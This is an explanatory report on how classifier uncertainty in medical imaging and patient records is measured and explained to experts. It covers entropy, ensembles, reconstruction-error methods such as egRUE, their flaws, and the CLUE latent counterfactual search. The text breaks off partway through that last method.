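# Explaining Model Uncertainty to Human Experts in High-Stakes Classification

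## What it means for a classifier to be unsure

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a skin lesion as benign or malignant, or a pair of fingerprints as coming from one source or two. In medicine and forensic science, its output usually goes to an expert, who remains responsible for the decision. Classifiers make mistakes, and many can give each label an uncertainty score, a number that measures how doubtful the label is. Newer research tries to explain this score by showing the expert which features of the case, rival classes or missing evidence make the label doubtful. It draws on statistics, explainable AI (the study of how to show people what drives a model's outputs) and the psychology of decision-making.

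In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight classes. The network mislabelled an image of an immature granulocyte, a white blood cell that has not finished developing. The cell's nucleus had an indentation, which is typical of an immature granulocyte but not of a mature neutrophil, the most common white cell in the blood. If a haematologist received the wrong label with a high uncertainty score, she could accept the label, overrule it, ask for more evidence (such as a sharper image or a different laboratory test) or decline to classify the cell.

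The right response to a high uncertainty score depends on the source of the doubt, which the score alone doesn't show. If the image is blurred, the haematologist needs another one. If the training data contained few cells of this kind and she has looked at thousands, she should rely on her own reading. If the score is high only because of a blot of stain next to the cell, she may reasonably accept the label. Some cells have no correct label, and she should report these as indeterminate. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* that certain classes of blood cell rest wholly on experts' visual judgement, with no independent test to confirm them, and that a diseased cell may fit no class.

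For a long time, medical models gave no warning when they were unsure. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) observed that physicians routinely ask a colleague about an unusual patient, and argued that a medical model should be able to return "I don't know" and so send the case to a person or prompt further tests. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 could not do this. Their paper is one of the origins of the work that follows, though they called for uncertainty scores and said very little about explaining them.

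### From class probabilities to an uncertainty score

A neural network classifier computes a raw score f for each class and turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class) = exp(f(class)) / sum of exp(f) over all classes

A neural network classifier gives each class a probability, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. "Unsure" here describes these probabilities, so a network that gives its top class 0.55 is less sure than one that gives its top class 0.97.

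An output of 0.75 can be read as a 75% chance only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated network gives predictions a probability of 75%, about 75% of them are correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of 53 papers, most of them on heart, brain and muscle recordings. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one constant before the scores are converted to probabilities. Developers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best match observed frequencies on cases not used in training.

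The top probability ignores how the rest is spread over the other classes. Entropy takes in the whole spread:

H(p) = − sum of p × log₂ p over all classes

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Two classes at 0.5 each give 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08. With eight classes, as in the blood-cell task, the maximum is 3 bits. For two classes, entropy and the top probability always rank cases in the same order of uncertainty. With more classes the rankings can differ, because a cell with a top probability of 0.5 has lower entropy when one other class holds most of the remaining probability than when it is spread across the other seven.

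Both measures take the class probabilities as given, but those probabilities may be unreliable. Kompa, Snoek and Beam showed this by fitting 1,000 simple statistical models, each to a different random resampling of the same dataset, and comparing the heart disease risks the models predicted for two patients. On the full data, the patients had similar predicted risks of 55% and 65%. Across the 1,000 models, however, the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. Kompa and colleagues would have flagged the second patient for more information before any clinical decision.

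For neural networks there are several ways to get a comparable spread.

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually one network design trained five to ten times from different random starting values. Every member classifies the new case, and the average of their class probabilities is the prediction. Disagreement among the members is a sign that the training data did not settle the answer. The drawback is that developers must train and store every member.

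Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. If they leave it on and run the same case through many times, each pass uses a slightly different network and can be treated as a member of the ensemble. This method needs no retraining, but it may take a hundred passes per case.

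A Bayesian neural network replaces the single best setting of its weights with a probability distribution over all possible settings, given the training data. Its prediction is the average of the predictions from all these settings, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so all practical versions approximate it. Researchers often treat ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as rough approximations too.

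Developers usually compare such methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In a test on retinal scans by Wang and colleagues, an ensemble reached 0.757, a Bayesian network 0.701 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.665. The ensemble therefore ranked the wrong prediction as more doubtful about three times in four, which is useful but far from safe.

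AUROC and calibration measure different things. A classifier that is right on 80% of cases and assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the score never varies. Temperature scaling would not help, and de Jong and colleagues stress that calibration after training cannot make a score better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. They also note that a network will sometimes guess correctly on a recording so noisy that it should be unsure, and AUROC then penalizes the appropriate uncertainty. Scores can also fail in worse ways, and developers need to look for those failures before showing the scores to experts.

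### Ambiguous cases and ignorant models

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data of the right kind could reduce. It is typically high when a case is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data. In heart recordings, a disconnected lead destroys the signal and causes aleatoric uncertainty. Slow drift in the baseline only makes the signal harder to learn from, so de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro count it as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

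An ensemble allows an estimate of each. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give the standard decomposition, which in words is:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average of the members' entropies + their disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies estimates the aleatoric part, since it measures the uncertainty within each member. The remainder is the epistemic part, called mutual information because it equals the information that the true label would be expected to give about which member to believe. It can never be negative, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least as high as the average of the members' entropies.

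Suppose five networks classify the same cell as either "immature granulocyte" or "mature neutrophil". The table gives the probability each network assigns to "immature granulocyte" in three situations, with the results in bits.

| Five networks' probabilities | Average | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
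| 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the second row, four members have an entropy of 0.08 bits each and one has 1 bit. The average is (4 × 0.08 + 1) / 5, or about 0.26 bits, and the remaining 0.74 bits of the total entropy are disagreement. A haematologist who saw only the averaged prediction or the total entropy could not tell the first row from the second.

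She should treat them differently. When all five networks give 0.5, their outputs all indicate that the image favours neither class. In theory, neither she nor the networks would gain anything from a second look at the same image, so she does better to get a new image, order a different test or report the cell as indeterminate. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro describe a heart-disease system built on this principle, in which patients go on to a more expensive scan only when the classifier of their electrocardiogram is uncertain. When two networks are nearly certain of one class and two are nearly certain of the other, the image may be perfectly clear to someone who knows such cells. Her own reading is most useful in this case, and the averaged label is least useful. Developers should collect more images like this one.

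As the third row shows, five networks trained on the same images can agree on the wrong label, so a low score does not guarantee that the label is correct.

Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues investigated how much of the uncertainty in classifying real blood cells is aleatoric, using CytoDiffusion, a classifier that learns to generate realistic cell images. On 1,000 test images, its accuracy rose with its confidence much as it would for an ideal observer detecting a noisy signal, so they infer that its uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. For one human expert whose results they show in detail, the classifier's confidence also predicted the expert's errors better than the experts' pooled confidence did, as one would expect if the same cells are hard for everybody. This evidence is indirect, and they grant that nobody can measure the aleatoric and epistemic parts directly.

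More generally, the two estimates affect each other, so a high "epistemic" number may not be truly epistemic. For example, if two networks' raw scores for "immature" over "mature" are +2 and −2, their probabilities of "immature" are 0.88 and 0.12, and their disagreement is 0.47 bits. With a more clearly immature cell, both raw scores might rise by 4, to +6 and +2. The gap between the scores is the same, but the probabilities are now 0.998 and 0.88, and the disagreement falls to 0.05 bits. The estimate of the networks' ignorance shrank because the case became less ambiguous. Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and co-workers that some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable if both are valid, and add that no current method fully achieves the independence one would want.

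De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that, with present methods, a clinic cannot build a rule that sends aleatoric cases to a new recording and epistemic cases to a clinician. They still recommend reporting the two parts of the uncertainty as best estimates, which seems right. A large disagreement between the networks is a good reason to discount the label, but a small disagreement beside a high total is weaker evidence that the image itself is ambiguous. The networks are imperfect, and a haematologist may well see something in the image that all five missed.

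*Automated sleep staging algorithms*, a 2022 editorial on machine scoring of sleep recordings, describes aleatoric uncertainty as inherent to a specific measurement setup. It is therefore "irreducible" only in the sense that recording more cases in the same way will not reduce it, and a different measurement might. So even if the uncertainty is split correctly, the haematologist still has to decide which further measurement to ask for.

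### Explaining the doubt

An uncertainty explanation describes what makes a model unsure about a case, whereas a prediction explanation describes why the model predicted a class. Fan (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that medical AI has developed prediction explanation and uncertainty estimation separately, with explanations that leave out how reliable the predictions are and uncertainty scores that come without reasons. In Fan's example, a surgeon may want to know whether the doubt stems from too little data on patients of a certain kind, a flaw in the image or the model itself.

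In the blood-cell image, the prediction explanation highlighted most of the central cell. An expert who saw only that explanation would have learned little more than that the network had based its classification on the cell. The uncertainty explanation that Wang, Duell and colleagues propose highlighted the nucleus, whose shape was the feature to examine.

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Getting a CLUE* that an uncertain prediction may depend a good deal on chance in training, such as the random starting values of the weights. Explaining that prediction then partly means explaining the effects of chance. They therefore propose that a system explain its prediction when it is confident and explain its uncertainty otherwise.

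Wang, Duell and colleagues give a second example, from lung cancer screening, in which the explanation pointed to information missing from the record. Their model wrongly predicted cancer for a 71-year-old man who drank and smoked, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. The explanation attributed 0.48 of this to the feature "Smoker", compared with 0.24 to sex and 0.11 to alcohol. An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that a yes or no was not enough and that one had to know how much the man smoked. Data from more patients with the same yes-or-no entry would not have supplied that detail, but asking the patient could have.

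An explanation can also show which classes are in doubt, rather than breaking the uncertainty down by feature. Toure and Stephens object to single scores because they hide this information. The score can be the same whether the model is unsure between two harmless conditions or between a harmless one and a dangerous one. The haematologist would also want to know which conditions are in doubt, and this may matter more to her than the shape of the nucleus.

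The distinction between what doubt is about and what causes it is older than any of these methods. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, defined uncertainty as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action, and classified it by its issue (what the decision maker is uncertain about) and its source (what causes the uncertainty). They analysed accounts by 102 students at Israel's military staff college, most of them officers, of decisions they had made under uncertainty. Their responses varied with the source. Officers torn between equally attractive options weighed pros and cons in 47% of instances, against 19% overall. Those who did not understand their situation more often tried to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by gathering information or asking advice (37% against 25%), and those who lacked information more often reasoned from assumptions (33% against 22%). These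 percentages are rough because the accounts were retrospective and some of the groups were small. More relevant to this report, none of the officers' accounts showed them putting a number on their doubt.

For the blood cell, the issue is which class it belongs to. The uncertainty score measures doubt about that issue, and the explanation has to give the source of the doubt. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro mention a related division in machine learning between vacuity (an absence of evidence for any class) and dissonance (evidence for several classes at once). They suggest that it may suit clinicians better than the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It is also closer to how the officers described their doubts.

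### Trust and reliance

Wang, Duell and colleagues, like many others, present their method as a remedy for a lack of trust. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the system's output, and researchers measure it by observing behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) traces the distinction to Lee and See's work on trust in automation, and criticises studies that measure behaviour and call the result trust. Trust and reliance do not always go together. A haematologist may distrust a classifier and still follow it because she has forty more slides to read.

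The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. Accepting a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Suppose a classifier labels 100 cells and gets 90 right. One haematologist accepts every label and ends with 90 correct. A second corrects all ten wrong labels but also overrules five right ones, ending with 95. The second made better use of the classifier while relying on it less, although the first might well have scored higher on a questionnaire about trust.

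Even a count of correct final decisions can mislead. When an expert and a model both choose the right label, she may have followed the model or reached the same answer independently. Many experiments therefore record the expert's judgement before and after she sees the output. Researchers can then measure how often she changed her answer when she was wrong and the model was right, and how often she kept it when she was right and the model was wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them. They concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, which limits how far the results apply to haematologists.

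The study by Wang, Duell and colleagues did use experts, though only five. They saw blood-cell images with the model's label and uncertainty score, and agreed with wrong labels in 12 of 30 responses, so the score alone was weak protection against over-reliance. The experts then saw the uncertainty explanation and reported whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the label. Because they did not give a revised label, their answers are more direct evidence of trust than of reliance.

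## Explaining uncertainty by what the model fails to reconstruct

A network trained on images of thousands of blood cells can compress an image of a new cell into a short list of numbers and then rebuild a close copy from that list. If the cell is unlike any in the training data, the copy tends to be poor, so the difference between the original and the copy can serve as an uncertainty score. The difference can also serve as an explanation, because it has a value for every pixel of an image or every entry in a patient's record, and the parts reconstructed worst are presumed to be the source of the uncertainty.

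An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that rebuilds it. The compressed numbers are the input's position in the network's latent space, and the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy is the reconstruction error. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits. Among 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, the shoe had the highest reconstruction error, at 0.062, while the highest error for any digit was 0.022.

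The idea goes back to 1992, when Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a small network that steered a test vehicle from camera images and also reconstructed each image. On a quarter-mile stretch where a single-lane path turned into a two-lane street, the reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. Pomerleau attributed this to the network's few internal units and narrow training, which left it unable to encode arbitrary images. He also came close to proposing an uncertainty explanation when he suggested that the pattern of reconstruction errors could be informative, since a fork in the road should produce a distinctive pattern.

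### RUE and egRUE

The Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (RUE) applies this idea to an ordinary classifier. The classifier's early layers act as the encoder, and its last layers turn the compressed numbers into a prediction. Developers train the classifier first. They then leave the encoder as it is and train a separate decoder to rebuild the inputs from the compressed numbers. Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, explain that training in two steps keeps the decoder from harming the predictions. The score is the sum of the absolute errors:

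RUE = sum of |original value − rebuilt value| over all features

A feature here is a pixel or an entry such as age. RUE counts an error in the background of an image as much as an equal error in the cell. In the blood-cell paper, Wang and colleagues therefore propose egRUE, which weights each error by the feature's importance to the prediction:

egRUE = sum of weight × |original value − rebuilt value| over all features

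The weights come from Expected Gradients, an attribution method that divides a model's output among the input features. For each feature, it takes the difference in value between the new case and a training case, multiplies it by the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature, and averages the results over a sample of training cases. Wang and colleagues drop the signs and rescale the values so that the weights add up to 1.

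The table shows both calculations for a case with three features.

| Feature | Reconstruction error | Importance weight | Contribution to RUE | Contribution to egRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.7 | 0.12 |

RUE attributes most of the uncertainty to the first feature, while egRUE attributes it equally to the first two. The two totals are on different scales, so the RUE of 0.7 and the egRUE of 0.12 can't be compared directly. The scores matter for how they rank cases, and their rankings can differ. A second case with errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0 and the same weights has a RUE of 0.5 and an egRUE of 0.25, so it ranks as less uncertain than the first case by RUE but more uncertain by egRUE.

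Both methods attribute none of the uncertainty to the third feature, although it accounts for 30% of the importance. A feature contributes nothing to the uncertainty if the decoder reconstructs it perfectly, no matter how important it is.

In the image of the misclassified immature granulocyte, RUE highlighted every cell, while egRUE highlighted only the nucleus. On a retinal scan that the classifier also got wrong, RUE highlighted many imaging artefacts, while egRUE highlighted the triangular area of swelling typical of the patient's disease. These two examples were selected, but they illustrate how the weights are meant to focus the explanation on relevant features.

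In the lung cancer case from the previous section, smoking, sex, alcohol and age accounted for 0.90 of the total score of 0.916, and diet, blood pressure and body mass index contributed nothing. The oncologist sensibly wanted to know how much the man smoked, but the formula does not include the number of cigarettes, so the oncologist supplied that part of the explanation. The 0.48 for "Smoker" means only that this entry weighed heavily in the prediction and that the decoder rebuilt the man's "yes" poorly, which might happen, for instance, if few smokers in the training data had a record like his.

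A zero means that the decoder rebuilt the value well or that the classifier gave it no weight. The value may still be clinically important. For example, Wang and colleagues describe the man's body mass index of 17.7 as good, but it is below the usual underweight threshold of 18.5, and an oncologist might want to ask about recent weight loss. The total of 0.916 is also not a 91.6% chance of error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, warns against reading a reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

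### Results on four medical datasets

Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on two sets of patient records from Singapore, one for lung cancer (17,464 people) and one for colorectal cancer (20,689), and on two sets of images, one of retinal scans and one of blood cells. They compared it with entropy, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian networks and several other scores.

On the retinal scans, egRUE separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.786, slightly above the ensemble's 0.757. On the blood cells, it reached 0.930. On the patient records, it had little or no advantage over entropy, which takes almost no computation. For lung cancer, egRUE's AUROC was 0.835 and entropy's was 0.814, with a spread of about 0.1 between repeated runs. For colorectal cancer, both scored 0.812.

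egRUE's clearest defeat was also on the colorectal data, where its correlation with the classifier's error was 0.602, compared with 0.703 for entropy. Among the most certain cases by each score, 1.6% of predictions were wrong under egRUE and none under entropy. The correlation test somewhat favours entropy, because Wang and colleagues measured error by a loss that depends on the same class probabilities as entropy. The count of confident mistakes does not have this bias. On lung cancer, egRUE did better on that count, with 0.8% wrong compared with 2.6% under entropy.

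Wang and colleagues report that correlation improved by 151–330% over ensembles. The upper figure appears to come from the colorectal data, where the ensemble's correlation with error was −0.262. The difference between −0.262 and 0.602 is 330% of 0.262, but a percentage gain over a negative correlation has no useful meaning. The ensembles were also inconsistent. On lung cancer, their correlation averaged 0.179 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.671, which suggests that they were a weak baseline on these records.

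In a separate test, the scores had to tell familiar images from out-of-distribution ones. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | egRUE | Ensemble | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | Same conditions, another source | 0.961 | 0.739 | 0.674 |
| Retinal scans | Other conditions | 0.977 | 0.497 | 0.386 |
| Retinal scans | Chest X-rays | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.826 |
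| Blood cells | Same cell types, another source | 0.997 | 0.847 | 0.657 |
| Blood cells | Other cell types, from bone marrow | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.884 |
| Blood cells | Chest X-rays | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.670 |

These are egRUE's best results, though the chest X-rays are an easy test. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly notes that photographs of the retina may be fairly simple to tell from other kinds of image. It adds that stray images, even chest X-rays, can enter an eye clinic's workflow by accident, so the easy test still has some practical value. Bone marrow cells are a harder and more realistic test for a blood-cell classifier, and the ensemble did as well as egRUE on them.

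The near-perfect score on blood cells from another source is harder to interpret, because those cells belong to the same classes as the training cells and the classifier may label many of them correctly. If a hospital's microscope or stain differs from those used for the training data, the haematologist could see a high uncertainty score on every slide. That would be a fair warning about the classifier, but it would not help her decide which cells to check.

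This also affects the results on wrong predictions. Half of the blood-cell test images, and 618 of the 1,618 retinal scans, came from a different source than the training images. If the classifier makes most of its mistakes on those images, a score that only detects the change of source will predict many of them. On the patient records, where Wang and colleagues added no cases from elsewhere, egRUE was little or no better than entropy at picking out errors. So the evidence supports egRUE mainly as a detector of unfamiliar cases.

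The importance weights modestly improved the correlation with error, which rose from RUE's 0.589 to 0.688 on lung cancer, from 0.542 to 0.602 on colorectal cancer and from 0.395 to 0.439 on retinal scans. egRUE's explanations also did better than RUE's in tests that remove the features with the highest uncertainty and retrain the model. egRUE takes about 0.002 seconds per case, a fifth of the ensemble's time.

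### Ambiguous cases and the error bound

Wang and colleagues assume that both the classifier and the decoder do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on others. If both assumptions hold, a bad copy from the decoder is a sign of a bad prediction.

The first assumption fails for cases that are common but ambiguous. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 nearly identical-looking cells, and experts labelled half of them "immature granulocyte" and half "mature neutrophil". A good classifier gives the next such cell a probability of 0.5 for each class. The decoder was trained on the same cells, so it can rebuild the new one almost perfectly. RUE and egRUE are then close to zero, and the explanation is blank. Reconstruction error rises when the training data contain few similar cases, which is one cause of epistemic uncertainty, but it may not reflect aleatoric uncertainty at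 all.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to exclude this. It states that there are two positive constants, a and b, such that for every case

a × RUE ≤ prediction error ≤ b × RUE

This cannot hold in general, because a RUE of zero would then guarantee a correct prediction. Two patients can have identical records even though only one has cancer, and they get the same prediction and the same RUE. If the decoder rebuilds their record exactly, the theorem implies that the classifier is exactly right about both of them, which is impossible.

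The proof avoids the contradiction by assuming an impractical network. Every layer is linear and invertible, so the encoder loses no information, whereas RUE depends on an encoder that has to discard some information. With an invertible encoder, a well-trained decoder could reconstruct every input perfectly, including the shoe. RUE would then be zero for every case, and the theorem would imply that the classifier never errs. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that the internal error behind a wrong label is the same quantity as the internal error behind a bad reconstruction.

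Even where the bound applies, it may be too loose to use. With three layers of 100 units each, the constant for the upper bound can include a factor of 100³, or one million, multiplied by the largest weight in each layer. The bound for egRUE also divides by the smallest importance weight. Wang and colleagues prove separately that a feature the classifier ignores has an importance weight of zero. This is desirable because it keeps irrelevant features out of the explanation, but it means the bound requires division by zero whenever such a feature exists. The theorems therefore add little to the case for the method, which depends on the experiments.

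Older experiments also indicate that reconstruction error and ambiguity are separate. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, studied photographs of the retina from people with diabetes. Doctors had graded some patients as having one healthy eye and one diseased eye, which made the patient's status ambiguous. Among images whose Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty was above a threshold, nearly 20% came from such patients, compared with about 8% of those below it. Dropout was much less reliable at recognising photographs of everyday objects as unfamiliar, so Leibig and colleagues needed a separate score for unfamiliarity. An autoencoder that rebuilt the classifier's internal features recognised these photographs well.

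*Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data using Semi-Supervised Autoencoders* (2021) gives more direct evidence, though on deliberately damaged data. Its measure of reconstruction uncertainty was about the same for right and wrong classifications, but its measure of model uncertainty was consistently higher for the wrong ones.

The obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of score, as *PaRCE* (2024) does. It uses the reconstruction error to estimate how likely the image is to be familiar, then combines that estimate with the classifier's probability for a class. It judges each error against the normal range for the predicted class, since some classes are harder to reconstruct than others. In *ARES* (2022), an error of 0.06 was high for two classes in one dataset and low for two others. A haematologist who saw the raw error could mistake an ordinary cell of a complicated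 type for an unfamiliar one.

In *Variational Encoder-Based Reliable Classification*, Bhushan, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined the reconstruction error with the labels of the most similar training cases. Mixed labels among those neighbours indicate ambiguity, and a high reconstruction error indicates some other problem. They tested the system on handwritten digits, half of which they had altered to fool the classifier. The classifier was right on 79% of the digits that passed the neighbour check alone and on 99% of those that passed both checks. The same attack was more successful on images of clothing, where 18% of the altered images passed both checks and the classifier mislabelled almost all of those.

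### Details that decoders always rebuild badly

A high reconstruction error can also be a false alarm. Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), who all also worked on egRUE, point out in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* that a classifier's encoder discards details it does not need, so the decoder cannot restore them, even for training images. In photographs of the retina, signs of glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) appear in the optic disc, the bright round area where the nerve leaves the eye. RUE's maps often highlighted the blood vessels instead, because fine vessels are hard to reconstruct.

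*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) reports an experiment that supports this account. A decoder rebuilt images better from the output of an encoder with random weights than from the output of a trained classifier, because learning to classify had removed information that the decoder needed.

Xu and colleagues propose comparing two reconstructed copies of an image with each other instead of with the original. One decoder works from the encoder's final layer and the other from the layer block before it. Both copies lack the fine vessels, so the vessels largely cancel out, and the remaining difference reflects the information lost in the encoder's last step. On retinal photographs from an unfamiliar source, the method reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best competing method. But a single decoder reached 0.86, so the second one hardly improved detection.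 Its benefit would have to lie in better maps, for which Xu and colleagues show example images where the optic disc stands out. They leave linking uncertainty to specific input features to future work.

egRUE addresses the same problem differently, by giving reconstruction errors in the vessels little weight if the classifier ignores the vessels. But it will still report vessels that are merely hard to reconstruct as a source of doubt if the classifier uses them.

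### Unfamiliar cases that decoders rebuild well

A detector that uses reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar cases fails most dangerously when the network accurately reconstructs a case unlike any in its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that this can happen and explain why in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. In a simple version of their argument, every training case consists of two equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.4, 0.4). An autoencoder can compress each pair to its average and rebuild it by writing the average twice. It reconstructs (0.2, 0.6) as (0.4, 0.4), and the total absolute error of 0.4 allows the detector to flag the pair as breaking the pattern. But it reconstructs (500, 500) with zero error, even though that pair is far from the training data.

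They found similar gaps in image networks. An autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 reconstructed an artificial shape that matched none of them with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. Another, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two almost perfectly, even though a classifier should be unsure about such an image.

Bouman and Heskes searched for these images on purpose, so their results show that such failures exist but not how often a clinic would encounter them. The failures also varied with the random starting values and even between rounds of training. They are hard to rule out because an autoencoder can pass every available test and still fail in this way on other inputs. Bouman and Heskes advise developers to search for inputs that cause these failures before relying on the reconstruction error.

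This problem occurs in practice with medical images. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) trained autoencoders on healthy images only, hoping they would fail to rebuild signs of disease. On one set of chest X-rays, an autoencoder with 128 numbers in its latent space had an AUROC of 0.486, slightly worse than chance, because it copied the disease along with everything else. With only 4 numbers, the AUROC rose to 0.613. For brain tumours, however, 32 numbers worked best (0.871), and reducing them to 4 lowered the AUROC to 0.708. They argue that the ideal latent space holds just enough information to rebuild a healthy image, and that the right size depends on the images.

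This fits Pomerleau's explanation of why his small steering network worked. It poses a difficulty for RUE and egRUE, though, because they share their encoder with the classifier. Developers cannot shrink that encoder freely, since it has to keep the information that distinguishes the classes.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defends reconstruction error on two conditions. The decoder must be able to rebuild familiar inputs, and the new input must land in the part of the latent space that familiar inputs occupy. Outside that region, a good reconstruction doesn't show that the input is familiar. Some networks, for example, reconstruct an all-black image as all black whatever they have learned. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) had already added a measure of distance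 in the latent space for a similar reason, although Bouman and Heskes found that unfamiliar inputs can land close to familiar ones there too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) drops reconstruction and instead tracks how an image changes as a generative model adds noise to it. This method outperformed earlier ones on twelve medical benchmarks.

Zhou's own solution is to compress the latent space heavily and reconstruct the classifier's internal features, which are far fewer than the pixels and leave out irrelevant detail. On one benchmark this reduced the false positive rate to 0.2%. However, it also makes the reconstruction errors less useful as explanations. A haematologist can look at the part of the image where a pixel error occurs, but an error in one of several hundred internal features has no location in the image, so she would learn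 that the cell is unfamiliar without learning what is unfamiliar about it.

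## Explaining uncertainty through a latent space

Reconstruction error can't explain to the haematologist why the classifier is uncertain about a cell that is common in the training data but ambiguous. A program can instead search the latent space for a similar cell that the classifier would be sure about and show her how the two differ. It can also show her where the ambiguous cell lies in the latent space among cells with known labels.

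The similar cell is a counterfactual, a changed version of the case that the classifier would label differently or with less uncertainty. If a slightly deeper indentation in the nucleus would remove the uncertainty, then the depth of the indentation is part of the reason for it. The explanation describes the classifier, not the biology. For example, a doctor can't learn anything about treatment from the fact that a classifier would be less uncertain if the patient were ten years younger.

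### Why a search among pixels fails

A program can search for a counterfactual by changing the image directly. It computes the gradient of the uncertainty score, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score. The score usually drops quickly, but the new image is often meaningless.

This happens because an image has many pixels. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, where each weight is +0.05 or −0.05, and the total for an ambiguous image is 0, which gives each class a probability of 0.5. The program raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers the others by 0.1. The total rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, and the probability of one class goes from 0.5 to 0.98. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person sees only grain over the same picture. The training data contain no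 images with this grain, so the classifier did not learn to be unsure about them.

Antorán and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits. One step along the gradient turned a doubtful digit into a noisy image with low entropy, partly by changing pixels that are blank in every digit. Across the doubtful test digits, a gradient step lowered the entropy by 0.60 on average, and a search through a latent space lowered it by 0.63. But the images from the gradient step were much further from the nearest training image than those from the search (6.9 compared with 4.4).

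The advantage of the latent search is less clear for tabular data, where a record with few entries leaves less room for meaningless changes. On credit card data with 23 features, the gradient step lowered the entropy by 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the latent search, and stayed closer to the training data. The average ratio of the two quantities still favoured the latent search.

### The CLUE search

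The latent search, called Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), considers only images that a generator can produce. The generator is a variational autoencoder, trained so that new points in its latent space also tend to decode into plausible images. For the digits, the latent space has 20 dimensions, so the program adjusts 20 numbers instead of 784 pixels.

For a position z in the latent space, the program computes a loss:

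loss(z) = uncertainty of the decoded image + weight × distance from the original image

The uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's prediction. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, which favours changing only a few pixels.

1. Encode the doubtful image to get the starting position z.
2. Decode z into an image.
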